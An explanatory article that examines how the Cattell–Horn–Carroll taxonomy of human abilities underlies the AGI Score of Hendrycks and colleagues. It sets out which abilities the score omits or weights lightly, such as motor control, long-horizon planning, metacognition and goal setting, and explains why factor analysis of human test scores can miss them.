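# Abilities missing from human intelligence taxonomies when those taxonomies are used to define AGI

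## Human intelligence tests, Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory and the AGI Score

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system whose abilities are as broad as a person's, but there is no agreed test for it. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought so too. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither man gave a definition or a threshold.

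One way to define AGI is to start from the abilities that psychologists have found in people. They have tested human intelligence for more than a century and sorted these abilities into a taxonomy, Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) turns ten domains from this taxonomy into a checklist for machines. A system's AGI Score is the share of the checklist that it passes, and 100% counts as AGI. The checklist's contents and omissions result from how psychologists built the taxonomy.

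### How psychologists build a taxonomy of abilities

A large group of people takes the same set of short tests. For each pair of tests, the researcher calculates a correlation, which is 1 when scores on the two tests rise together in a straight line and 0 when a person's score on one doesn't help predict their score on the other. The table below gives an invented example with four tests. In a matrix puzzle, the test-taker picks the shape that completes a patterned grid, and in a number series, they work out the next number.

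| | Vocabulary | General knowledge | Matrix puzzles | Number series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| General knowledge | 0.72 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Matrix puzzles | 0.36 | 0.32 | 1 | 0.48 |
| Number series | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 1 |

Every correlation is positive, so people who do well on one test tend to do well on the others. Vocabulary correlates strongly with general knowledge, and matrix puzzles correlate fairly strongly with number series, but correlations between tests from different pairs are weaker.

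Factor analysis is a statistical method that explains such a table by a few unseen quantities, called factors. If a single factor accounted for the correlations among all four tests, the correlation between any two tests would be the product of their loadings, where a test's loading is its correlation with the factor. The four tests can be split into two pairs in three ways. With a single factor, multiplying the correlation within one pair by the correlation within the other would give the same result for every split. In the table, pairing vocabulary with general knowledge and matrix puzzles with number series gives 0.72 × 0.48, or about 0.35, while each of the other two splits gives about 0.09, so one factor is not enough to explain the correlations.

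Two factors are enough to reproduce the correlations in the table. Vocabulary and general knowledge have loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 on one factor, matrix puzzles and number series have loadings of 0.8 and 0.6 on the other, and the two factors correlate at 0.5. Tests on the same factor correlate at the product of their loadings, so vocabulary and general knowledge correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. For tests on different factors, the product also includes the correlation between the factors, so vocabulary and matrix puzzles correlate at 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36.

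Real studies use many more tests, no set of factors reproduces the table exactly, and the analyst has to decide how many factors to keep and what to call them. "Acquired knowledge" and "reasoning" would be natural names here, but they come from looking at the tests, because the arithmetic yields only the grouping. The grouping also doesn't show what goes on in anybody's head. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026), a paper on the testing of AI models, describes a factor loading as a record of association in a fitted model, not evidence of an internal mechanism.

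The two invented factors correlate at 0.5, so the same procedure can be applied to them. A single higher factor on which each has a loading of about 0.71 would account for this correlation, since 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5. Psychologists call this higher factor *g*, for general intelligence. It summarizes the tendency of all the test scores to rise together.

### The three levels of CHC theory

Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory is named after three psychologists. Raymond Cattell separated fluid intelligence, the capacity to reason in novel situations, from crystallized intelligence, the knowledge and skill gained through learning. His student John Horn added more broad abilities, and neither man's model had a general factor above them. In *Human Cognitive Abilities* (1993), John Carroll reanalyzed decades of factor-analytic studies and proposed a three-layer model with a general factor, *g*, at the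 top. Later writers, notably Kevin McGrew, merged Carroll's model with that of Cattell and Horn.

In the merged theory, *g* is alone at the top level. The middle level holds the broad abilities, such as fluid reasoning, processing speed and visual processing. The bottom level holds narrow abilities, each close to a particular kind of test. For example, fluid reasoning includes the narrow ability of induction, which means finding the rule behind a set of examples. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) describes the broad abilities as related but distinguishable, meaning that a person who is strong in one is likely, but not certain, to be good at the others.

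The broad abilities in CHC theory include some that are not intellectual in the everyday sense, such as touch, smell, and the psychomotor and kinesthetic abilities, which concern control of the body and the sense of its position. Anyone who adapts the theory to machines has to decide what to do with these. The rating scheme in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) takes five task domains from CHC theory, one of them sensory and motor, and gives a system 0, 0.5 or 1 in each. Hendrycks and colleagues started from the same taxonomy but left out motor skill and touch. A definition of AGI can therefore cite the theory in support of its categories, but hardly in support of its selection among them. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares rival definitions of AGI, makes the same distinction. According to the paper, the theory arose independently of any judgment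 about AI, whereas the people who wrote the definition later adapted the tests and set the weights at their own discretion.

According to Hendrycks and colleagues, almost all the major clinical intelligence tests, which an examiner gives to one person at a time, moved towards CHC theory as their blueprint in the late 1990s and the 2000s. Test designers choose which broad abilities to cover, write subtests for each, and then give the whole battery to a reference sample so that an individual's result can be compared with it. On the widely used Wechsler scale, the average is 100 and the standard deviation, the typical distance from the average, is 15. An IQ therefore shows how a person's result compares with other people's. Hendrycks and colleagues consider CHC theory the best-validated model of human intelligence, though they also refer readers to a critical 2019 paper by Gary Canivez and Eric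 Youngstrom.

All this evidence concerns people, and AI models may have a different structure of abilities. The limited evidence on models suggests that their structure can change quickly. In one analysis, *When benchmark inferences do not compose* extracts the first principal component of AI models' scores on four benchmarks, which is the single weighted sum that captures the most variation among models. This component captured 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and 2024, but 64% once models that reason at length before answering arrived. Four benchmarks make a small battery, but such a large, fast drop is a reason not to assume that a human hierarchy of abilities carries over to machines.

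### What Hendrycks and colleagues measure

*A Definition of AGI*, published in October 2025, has 33 authors, including lead author Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, and McGrew. The paper informally defines AGI as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning breadth and depth respectively. To make this measurable, it gives ten domains 10 points each and scores two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025, out of 100.

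| Domain (10 points each) | What the tasks involve | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to composing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Novel problems, including deduction and induction | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in text, sound and images | 2 | 4 |
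| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluent recall without made-up answers | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and generating images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Each domain's points are divided among narrower abilities. Reading and writing, for instance, has 1 point for letters and 3 each for reading comprehension, writing and English usage. GPT-4 did not get the point for letters, which Hendrycks and colleagues attribute to its poor understanding of the characters within a word. Speed has ten tasks worth 1 point each, including a reaction-time test and one in which the system moves a mouse pointer.

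To assign an AGI Score, a grader tests the system by hand instead of giving it a fixed exam. Hendrycks and colleagues describe each task and give sample questions, and the grader also uses whatever good benchmarks exist at the time. To test long-term memory storage, for example, the grader might ask for the name of someone the system met the day before. Doing well on a particular dataset is usually necessary for the points but not sufficient, and the grader should reword the test questions or use similar ones to catch a system that has trained on them. Because the definition isn't tied to a particular benchmark, it doesn't become outdated when a benchmark does, but the score depends on the grader's judgement. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that different people could arrive at different estimates, and say that readers can decide whether a given grader was reasonable.

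Hendrycks and colleagues also try to separate an ability from a workaround for its absence, which they call a "capability contortion". A model can seem to remember a project because its user supplies the entire history each time. The model is then using working memory in place of long-term storage, which they argue breaks down over days or weeks of accumulated material. Similarly, a model that searches the web to avoid factual errors is compensating for unreliable recall. In this respect the AGI Score is a stricter measure than success at a job, which doesn't depend on how the system does the work. They say they do not mean the score to predict automation or economic value.

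In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) attribute the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 mainly to image and audio support, a longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) and better mathematics. Adam Khoja is one of the AGI Score's 33 authors. Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage.

Because the AGI Score is a plain sum, a system can make up for having no long-term memory by being good at other things. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a system with 90% overall and 0% for long-term memory storage would have a sort of amnesia. In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages that penalize low scores more and more severely, and takes the mean result across the family. This lowers GPT-4's score to 7% and GPT-5's to 24%. (He starts from 58% for GPT-5, a point above the figure in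 the current version of *A Definition of AGI*.) The correction greatly lowers the score of an uneven system but leaves a perfect score unchanged, since ten scores of 100% average to 100% by any method. Even at a full score, it is still an open question whether the ten domains were the right ones.

### Scores for newer models

The scores of 27% and 57% date from 2025, and newer models have since overtaken the ones they describe. Nobody appears to have published an AGI Score for a later model. In August 2026, the website that Hendrycks and colleagues keep for the definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and in September 2026, Jolakoski and colleagues still used GPT-5's domain scores to represent a frontier model. AGI Society compared GPT-6 Astra's results with a long list of proposed tests for AGI and found that Astra had not been directly evaluated on some of the dimensions those tests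 cover.

A new total would very likely be higher than 57%, but how much higher is a guess. In October 2025, Khoja forecast a 50% chance that some company would publicly release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on Khoja and Hiscott's article, he wrote that the latest models had made him more confident in the forecast. If he is roughly right, someone will have to decide within a few years what a score close to 100% means.

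### Five groups of abilities at issue

Several abilities that people ordinarily count as part of being capable have little or no place among the ten domains. Motor and embodied skill is the control of a body or robot to act on physical objects, using coordination, dexterity and touch. Long-horizon planning is choosing, ordering and revising many dependent steps over hours, days or longer. Agency, a related ability, is pursuing goals in an environment without being told each step. Metacognition is knowledge of one's own thinking and the ability to monitor and adjust it. Executive control keeps behaviour directed towards a goal, for example by holding back a habitual response or switching between tasks. Open-ended goal pursuit is finding, setting and revising one's own goals when nobody has specified the task or what would count as success.

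If the tasks behind the AGI Score hardly touch these abilities, does a system with a full score have general intelligence?

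## Which abilities the AGI Score counts and which it leaves out

Abilities are missing or nearly missing from the AGI Score for three reasons. Hendrycks and colleagues dropped touch, although CHC theory lists it. They kept only a small piece of planning, worth 1 point out of 100. Metacognition is missing because CHC theory has no such broad ability for them to adopt. They could restore touch from CHC theory and give planning more points, but they would need another source for metacognition.

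### Broad abilities in the taxonomy but not in the score

Psychologists disagree on how many broad abilities CHC theory has. According to *The Precipitous Decline in Reasoning and Other Key Abilities with Age*, Horn and Carroll arrived at roughly the same eight to ten abilities, while leading experts now think research supports perhaps as many as 20. Recent versions of the theory have 17, according to *Cognitive–Mathematics Relations*, a pooled analysis of studies on cognitive abilities and mathematics.

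In their appendices, Hendrycks and colleagues note which CHC abilities each part of the checklist resembles, naming 13 broad abilities in all. Published versions of the theory contain four more that have no counterpart in the AGI Score: smell, touch, and the psychomotor and kinesthetic abilities. Psychomotor speed, or how fast a person can move, is a partial exception because the appendices link the speed domain to it, though less closely than to the speed of thinking and reacting.

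Hendrycks and colleagues list the deliberate exclusion of some faculties among the limitations of their definition. Their example is the kinesthetic abilities in "alternative frameworks like Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences", in which the psychologist Howard Gardner divides intelligence into several separate kinds. The 2012 version of CHC theory also lists all four of the bodily abilities above, though a reader could easily conclude from this example that CHC theory has none. McGrew, who co-wrote that version, is also an author of *A Definition of AGI*, so the group knew about these abilities when it chose to leave them out.

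The AGI Score leaves out physical abilities because it is meant to measure the mind, not the quality of its actuators and sensors, the parts that move and perceive. This distinction works for the strength of a robot's arm or the resolution of its camera. It works less well for coordination, because a person or robot with excellent limbs can still be clumsy. The score also applies the distinction unevenly, since it gives 10 points to speed, and an AI system's speed depends partly on the chips it runs on. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) presents a competing list of faculties from Google DeepMind that leaves out speed because it depends on things like hardware and network connections as well as on thinking.

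There are better arguments for leaving out physical abilities. According to *High-stakes psychomotor ability assessment*, a study of airplane-tracking tasks in military selection, researchers have no agreed definition of psychomotor ability, and many lines of research suggest that it is largely independent of cognitive ability. Psychomotor tests require complex muscular responses, while ordinary cognitive tests require very little movement. The case for including touch is even weaker, because *The Precipitous Decline in Reasoning and Other Key Abilities with Age* lists it among three broad abilities that remain unconfirmed. Some test designers also separate physical abilities from cognition. In *Taxonomy of cognitive abilities and measures for assessing artificial intelligence*, a chapter in an Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) volume, Kyllonen describes a set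 of about 100 measures from the US National Institutes of Health that puts motor ability, sensation and cognition in separate categories.

Researchers also routinely select from the taxonomy. In *CHC Broad & Narrow Abilities Measured*, Alfonso, Zinkiewicz and Flanagan (2022) found that 13 of the 17 broad abilities and 48 of the more than 80 narrow ones appear frequently on the tests they reviewed. *Cognitive–Mathematics Relations* focuses on only nine broad abilities, and a researcher who studies mathematics can reasonably ignore smell. Such a selection is harder to justify in a definition of general intelligence, which is meant to be broad. People disagree about how much of that breadth should be physical.

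### Abilities that survive as a fragment

The AGI Score gives a single point for long-horizon planning, which it tests with puzzles. To earn the point, a system needs at least 90% on each of two benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), one with planning problems in ordinary language and the other about rearranging stacks of blocks. In the example that Hendrycks and colleagues give, a traveller has 14 days and wants to spend 4 days in London, 5 in Bucharest and 7 in Reykjavik. The only direct flights connect London with the other two cities, and the traveller has to meet a friend in Bucharest between days 10 and 14. The answer is Reykjavik on days 1 to 7, London on days 7 to 10 and Bucharest on days 10 to 14, with each flight day counting for both cities.

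The solver of such an itinerary puzzle has every constraint from the start, nothing changes along the way, and nobody has to carry out the plan. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (Fang, Wo et al., 2026) proposes a different list of abilities for language models and defines planning much more widely. Its definition includes framing the problem, gathering evidence, choosing and ordering actions, carrying them out, and revising the plan once the results come in. The itinerary puzzle tests little beyond ordering actions. GPT-5 received the full point for planning, so the AGI Score cannot register any progress in planning since 2025.

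The AGI Score still tests executive control in two places. One is the point for adaptation, which depends on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. Psychologists have long used this test to study how people switch between rules. The test-taker sorts cards that differ in the colour, shape and number of their symbols, without being told the rule, and learns only whether each choice was right. The rule then changes without warning, and the test-taker has to notice the change and find the new rule. A system earns the point if it makes fewer than 15 errors in total and has not simply memorized the test. GPT-5 did not earn the point.

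Less obviously, the long-term memory domain also tests the ability to hold back a habit. Hendrycks and colleagues include the Stroop task under the quick naming of objects, which is worth 1 point. In this task, people see the name of a colour in ink of another colour, such as the word "red" in green, and have to name the ink colour. Reading is so habitual that the mismatch slows people down, and psychologists use the delay to measure how well somebody holds back a habit. To pass, a system needs a delay of less than 90 milliseconds. A machine's delay could be short because it is good at holding back the habit or because it has no such habit.

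The only motor skill the AGI Score counts is moving a mouse pointer. In this test, worth 1 point, the system might have to draw as many rough circles as it can in 30 seconds, sketch the outline of a *Tyrannosaurus rex*, or close browser tabs one by one. Hendrycks and colleagues do not assume that an AGI has a body, so the system can use a virtual mouse. Moving a virtual pointer involves speed and aim, as hand movements do, but not weight, friction, grip or touch. Neither GPT-4 nor GPT-5 earned the point.

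The visual domain also tests an ability related to the body, which it calls embodied reasoning. One question shows a suitcase with several coloured lines over it and asks which line the zipper should follow to start closing. A system has to do well on questions like this, along with mental rotation, chart reading and other tasks, to get the 2 points for visual reasoning. The question tests whether the system can judge a movement in a picture. People can often judge movements that they perform badly themselves, so a correct answer is weak evidence of dexterity.

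Hendrycks and colleagues give planning one point, the same as musical judgment, which includes deciding which of two notes is higher, and simple reaction time, where one task is to say "hello" immediately after reading the instruction. Induction, which is in the same domain as planning, gets 4 points. They describe their weights as one of many reasonable choices, and they weight the ten domains equally because they do not know which abilities matter most in AI systems. Equal weighting explains why reasoning has 10 points, but not why planning has only one of them.

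### Abilities without a broad factor in CHC theory

The 17 broad abilities do not include metacognition, goal setting or initiative, which is the readiness to begin something without a request. The taxonomy explains why Hendrycks and colleagues did not find these abilities in their source. It only partly explains why the score omits them, because the checklist includes other abilities for which they name no specific match in CHC theory. Their notes match deduction and induction with narrow abilities, but give no match for planning, adaptation or theory of mind, which is the ability to work out what other people believe and want. These three are worth 4 points together. Hendrycks and colleagues could have gone beyond the narrow abilities for metacognition too.

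Executive control is harder to place. Kyllonen uses a common definition that combines working memory, inhibitory control and mental flexibility. He describes the research on it separately from the factor-analytic tradition, but reports that executive function, working memory, attention and fluid reasoning overlap strongly, and that other researchers have fitted tests of executive function into CHC theory. On this view, the theory already contains executive control under other names. The notes in *A Definition of AGI* give this view some support, because they list attentional control, a narrow ability within working memory, beside a task in which the system updates a short list of numbers. Someone who accepts this view would count some or all of the working memory points toward executive control.

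The closest the checklist comes to testing metacognition is its 4-point section on hallucinations, the made-up answers that AI models present as fact. One question is about the strategy that won Napoleon's South African campaign, and the correct answer is that there was no such campaign. The system also needs a hallucination rate below 5% on a benchmark of short factual questions, without access to search. A model can do well by recognizing the limits of its knowledge and declining to answer, but it can also do well by answering 96% of the questions correctly and confidently guessing the rest, so a good result doesn't necessarily show metacognition.

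A model that declines to answer draws on self-knowledge and self-monitoring, but Burnell and colleagues also count control as part of metacognition, which means using that information to change strategy. The hallucination questions leave out much of what people use metacognition for during long tasks, such as noticing a mistake made an hour earlier or giving up a method that isn't working.

Goal setting does not have even a loose counterpart in the checklist, because the grader sets every task. The closest item, in the long-term memory domain, concerns personal preferences. A user might tell the system to always use a certain kind of comma or to sign off emails in a particular way. A week later the system should still do so without a reminder, but the goal is the user's. By contrast, Kyllonen notes that ACT-R, a long-running computer model of human cognition, has a separate module for goals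 alongside those for memory, perception and movement.

Hendrycks and colleagues appear to regard autonomy as separate from AGI. They define several other kinds of AI that could arrive before or after it. One is "Self-Sustaining AI", which can operate indefinitely on its own, acquire resources and defend its existence. Another is "Replacement AI", which does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people. They point out that these include physical tasks, unlike the tasks that define AGI. By their definitions, a system that did nothing until someone gave it a task could still be an AGI. This position is coherent, but it departs from the everyday idea of a well-educated adult, who can usually find things to do without being told.

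A defender of the AGI Score could also reply that the missing abilities are combinations of abilities already on the list. "A Definition of AGI" makes this argument for social intelligence, which has no domain of its own. Understanding how others would feel comes under common sense, recognizing facial expressions under vision, and theory of mind under reasoning. The paper also stresses that the ten domains depend on one another and that complex tasks rarely use only one. The argument has some force for long-horizon planning, which needs memory storage and reasoning, each worth 10 points. But the paper doesn't match the components of goal setting or self-monitoring to items on the list, as it does for social intelligence. A system could also have all the components of an ability and still fail to combine them over several days of work, and the checklist contains no task of that length. Its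 long delays apply to memory tests, in which the system has to recall or use something after 48 hours or a week of other experiences.

### What the missing abilities are worth in points

A system that earns every point except those for planning, adaptation and pointer fluency would have an AGI Score of 97%, above the 95% in Khoja's forecast. It would lose more points if more checklist items counted as tests of the abilities at issue. The table adds items in order, starting with the clearest cases.

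| Items that a system fails | Points lost | Running total | Remaining score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning, adaptation, pointer fluency | 3 | 3 | 97% |
| Avoiding hallucinations, counted as metacognition | 4 | 7 | 93% |
| All of working memory, counted as executive control | 10 | 17 | 83% |
| Naming (Stroop task) and visual reasoning (embodied questions) | 3 | 20 | 80% |

The later rows count too many points. Working memory consists of ten tasks worth 1 point each, and six of them have little to do with executive control, such as recalling a set of images, remembering which picture went with which word, and answering questions about a film. The other four require the system to change or update what it is holding in mind, though one of these may only involve repeating a sentence in a deeper voice. Counting only those four would reduce the running total in the third row from 17 to 11. The last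 row also overstates the loss, since a system that failed the embodied questions would lose both points for visual reasoning even if it were excellent at reading charts.

The AGI Score gives no points for control of a physical body, touch, goal setting or initiative, so a system that cannot pick up a cup and has never chosen a project for itself can score 100%.

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the ten domain scores along with the total, because a total can hide a serious defect. This works for their example of a system without long-term memory storage, whose profile includes a zero. A system that fails the three fragments still scores 8 out of 10 for reasoning and 9 out of 10 for speed, so its defects look minor. The profile of a system without motor skill or goals of its own shows nothing unusual, because none of the ten domains covers them.

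Fourati's stricter averaging, which gives uneven profiles lower scores, does little to change this. An average cannot be lower than its lowest input, so a system with 8 in reasoning, 9 in speed and 10 everywhere else would still score at least 80% under his method. His correction is useful when a weakness covers a whole domain, but each weakness here covers only a tenth of a domain or falls outside all ten.

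### What other lists include

Levels of AGI, an earlier framework that Google DeepMind proposed in 2023, describes stages on the way to AGI by how capable and how general a system is. In 2026, Burnell and colleagues set out to specify which abilities a general system should have. They say that several earlier efforts, including the work of Hendrycks and colleagues, fail to cover the full breadth of human cognition.

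Their own list has ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the eight. Generation includes operating a computer, using tools and motor control, which they define as control of a body or robotic actuators. Executive functions include setting and maintaining goals, planning, holding back habitual responses, switching between tasks, resolving conflicts between goals, and working memory.

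Fang and colleagues list 14 domains for language models, including metacognition, creativity, and a combined domain for planning and decision-making. They left out fine motor control because they kept only human abilities with a meaningful counterpart in the behaviour of language models. This rule is sensible for a model that only produces text, but it would be a poor way to define general intelligence, because the systems being tested would determine what counts as an ability.

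| Ability | CHC theory | AGI Score | DeepMind's ten faculties | 14 domains for language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control of a body | Two broad abilities | None (1 point for a mouse pointer) | Part of generation | Excluded |
| Touch and smell | Two broad abilities | None | Mentioned, without detail | No domain |
| Speed | Three broad abilities | 10 points | Measured separately | No domain |
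| Planning | No broad ability | 1 point | Part of executive functions | A domain, with decision-making |
| Inhibition and switching | Attentional control, a narrow ability | About 2 points | Part of executive functions | Partly, under attention and creativity |
| Metacognition | No broad ability | At most 4 points, through hallucinations | A faculty | A domain |
| Goal setting | No broad ability | None | Part of executive functions | Part of planning |

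DeepMind's list covers more of the missing abilities than the AGI Score does, but a place on the list does not guarantee much weight. Burnell and colleagues want to compare AI systems with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, and to report a percentile for each faculty. The simplest method they mention is to combine the results of all the tasks within a faculty. Motor control would then share one generation score with writing, programming and speech, so a system that writes well but cannot control movement might still score well. Goal setting has the same problem because it is one of six executive functions, and it is defined in a single sentence.

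DeepMind's list also has omissions. DeepMind mentions touch, smell and the sense of temperature as useful for a system that cooks or works in manufacturing, but does not develop them because it is unclear how much these senses matter for intelligent behaviour. It also sets aside propensities, meaning what a system tends to do as opposed to what it can do, such as how willing it is to take risks and how well it matches human values. Initiative arguably belongs with these, since two systems may be equally able to pursue a goal while only one ever starts without a request. If so, there is a good reason to leave initiative off the list, because a test of ability is the wrong way to measure it, but someone still has to measure it before calling a system as capable as a person.

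Many of the listed abilities also lack good tests. In March 2026, Burnell and Kelly announced in *Measuring progress toward AGI* a competition with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five abilities where they saw the largest gap: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Despite its omissions, the AGI Score had concrete tasks and pass marks from the beginning, while much of DeepMind's framework still lacked them.

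Research effort is uneven too. Fang and colleagues classified 15,934 papers on language models from four large conferences between 2023 and 2025. Of these, 13.5% directly studied planning and decision-making, a share exceeded only by reasoning and the understanding of meaning in language. Only 3% directly studied metacognition. Nearly all of those papers dealt with how models monitor their own thinking, and only 17% dealt with what models know about their own abilities. AI models classified the papers and two experts checked a sample of 50, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Even so, planning is among the most heavily studied abilities of language models, and it accounts for 1% of the AGI Score.

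A longer list also has drawbacks. Kyllonen, who considered how to use human abilities to assess AI, wanted a comprehensive list whose entries overlap as little as possible. He reports that critics of CHC theory think its list of abilities is already too long, with too little evidence for some of them, though he suggested adding two himself, emotional intelligence and collaboration. Entries within the newer lists overlap a good deal. Burnell and colleagues place working memory under executive functions but acknowledge that it also draws on memory, attention and sometimes reasoning, and Fang and colleagues state that their domains are not mutually exclusive. In a sum like the AGI Score, overlapping entries would count the same weakness twice.

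The taxonomies are also based on different evidence. CHC theory rests on factor analysis of test scores. Burnell and colleagues draw on laboratory experiments, brain imaging, computer models and studies of patients, and Fang and colleagues began with topics that recur in textbooks. Metacognition is on both of their lists but is not one of CHC theory's broad abilities. That could mean that it is not a distinct ability, or that correlations between test scores are a poor way to find it.

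## Why factor analysis of human test scores misses some abilities

Factor analysis finds patterns in the differences between people's scores. Salthouse and Davis, in *Organization of cognitive abilities and neuropsychological variables across the lifespan*, say the structures it produces reflect the dimensions along which people vary. An ability that matters a great deal to everyone can therefore be missing from the taxonomy. It would become a factor only if several tests in the battery measured it, the people tested differed in it, the scores measured those differences accurately, and the testing conditions required people to use it. Metacognition, long-horizon planning, executive control and initiative each seem to fail at least one of these requirements.

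### Abilities that no test in the battery measures

A factor is something that several tests share, so an ability that no test measures can't become one. A single test of an ability isn't enough either. Suppose a researcher gives people tests of vocabulary, general knowledge, matrix puzzles and number series, plus one test of planning, which has a loading of 0.5 on the reasoning factor. The square of a loading is the share of a test's variance that the factor explains, so reasoning explains 25% of the variance in planning scores. The other 75% mixes measurement error with whatever is peculiar to planning, and the researcher can't separate them.

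With three planning tests, a researcher could separate planning from reasoning. If each test had a loading of 0.5 on reasoning and the tests had nothing else in common, any two would correlate at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If they actually correlated at 0.5, the researcher would need another factor to explain the excess, and would probably name it planning. The taxonomy would then have a new entry, even though people's abilities had not changed.

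CHC theory includes movement abilities because psychologists gave people batteries of movement tests. Hendrycks and colleagues chose to leave movement out of the AGI Score, so factor analysis did not cause that gap.

Long-horizon planning is harder to include in a test battery because testing sessions are short. Salthouse and Davis combined data from more than 3,400 people aged 5 to 93, whose sessions usually lasted one to two hours. One of their planning tests was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the test-taker moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With four disks, the shortest solution takes 15 moves, and the adults needed about 27 on average. As in the AGI Score's itinerary puzzle, the test-taker can see the whole problem from the start. To study planning over two weeks in the same way, researchers would have to follow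 hundreds of people through several two-week projects each, score all the projects on a common scale, and give everyone the ordinary tests as well.

Metacognition is missing because ordinary intelligence tests record whether an answer is right and sometimes how long it took, but usually not how sure the test-taker is. Without confidence ratings, factor analysis can't find a factor for self-monitoring. Researchers could collect these ratings on several tests and check whether people who judge their own answers well on one test also do so on the others. This would cost much less than following them through two-week projects.

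None of this casts doubt on the factors in CHC theory. Salthouse and Davis chose 18 scores to represent known abilities such as fluid reasoning, verbal memory and speed, and the scores were related to their factors in much the same way among children, students and older adults. This is good evidence that these dimensions are stable across life, but it has no bearing on abilities the 18 scores didn't measure.

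### Abilities that nearly everyone has

Test designers want to tell people apart, so a question that everybody answers correctly is useless to them. Its scores have no variance, so its correlation with any other question is undefined and it drops out of the analysis. Factor analysis misses abilities that everybody has for the same reason. For example, half an hour into a test, almost every healthy adult still remembers that they are taking a test and what the examiner asked them to do. People rely on this ability constantly, and a machine might lack it, but people differ in it so little that it could hardly produce a factor.

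Salthouse and Davis's results for the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which the AGI Score uses to measure adaptation, come close to this situation. In their version, a person completes a category by correctly sorting ten cards in a row, and the test ends after six categories or 128 cards.

| Group | Average categories completed (of 6) | Standard deviation | Link to fluid reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
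| Children, 5 to 17 | 4.5 | 1.8 | 0.94 |
| Students, 18 to 22 | 5.6 | 1.1 | 0.32 (not statistically significant) |
| Adults, 23 to 93 | 4.9 | 1.8 | 0.46 |

The last column comes from a model that also includes verbal memory and speed, where 0 means no link and values near 1 mean a very strong one. The students scored close to the maximum on card sorting, their scores varied least, and their link to reasoning was weakest. A psychologist who had tested only students might conclude that card sorting has little to do with reasoning. Near-maximum scores can't be the whole explanation for the differences between groups, since the adults' scores varied as much as the children's and still showed a weaker link. The children's ages also covered 12 years of rapid development, and because older children do better at nearly everything, this age range strengthens the correlations among their scores.

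GPT-5 failed the AGI Score's version of this test in 2025, so a task on which students get similar scores may still distinguish a machine from students.

The choice of participants also narrows the differences between them. Nobody in Salthouse and Davis's sample reported a learning disability, a major psychiatric illness or a head injury that had affected their behaviour, and the older participants all lived independently. These precautions are sensible in a study of healthy people, but they exclude those most likely to lack an ability that everyone else has, such as patients with frontal lobe damage.

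*Binet's Error* argues that the growth of intelligence with age and the differences between individuals involve different mechanisms. An ability that every child acquires at about the same age may be central to development but contribute almost nothing to the ranking of adults.

*Can we measure individual differences in cognitive measures reliably via smartphones?* describes two research traditions in psychology. Experimenters look for universal processes and prefer participants who resemble one another, because an effect then stands out more clearly, while correlational researchers need participants who differ. CHC theory comes from the correlational tradition, so an ability that experimenters study closely can be missing from it.

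### Small differences and noisy scores

People may differ in an ability by too little for a test to measure the differences well. Psychologists call a test reliable if it ranks people consistently from one occasion to the next. In simplified form, the formula is:

reliability = variance between people ÷ (variance between people + error variance)

A hypothetical task scores people by how many milliseconds a distraction slows them down. If true scores have a standard deviation of 20 ms and measurement error has one of 30 ms, the variances are 400 and 900. True differences between people then account for 400 ÷ 1,300 of the total variance, a reliability of 0.31. On a vocabulary test where true scores have a standard deviation of 9 points and the error has one of 3, the reliability is 81 ÷ 90, or 0.90.

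Low reliability weakens every correlation between the task and other tests. The observed correlation is the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If the ability behind the distraction task truly correlates with vocabulary at 0.6, the observed correlation will be about 0.6 × √(0.31 × 0.90) = 0.32. Two distraction tasks of this quality, with a true correlation of 0.6, would correlate at only about 0.19. In a sample of 100 people, a correlation must reach about 0.2 to be statistically significant, so a researcher could easily conclude that the two tasks have nothing in common. Factor analysis allows for error by giving a noisy test a low loading, but when every test of an ability is noisy, the factor itself becomes hard to detect.

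Many of the standard tasks for executive control have this problem. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, gave groups of about 40 to 60 students seven well-known laboratory tasks twice, three weeks apart. The table shows the reliability of the main scores. Where there are two figures, two groups took the task. By convention, 0.8 is excellent, 0.6 good and 0.4 moderate.

| Task | Score | Reliability |
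|---|---|---|
| Press a key for most letters but not for one of them | Wrong presses | 0.76, 0.76 |
| Name the ink colour of a conflicting colour word (Stroop) | Extra time | 0.60, 0.66 |
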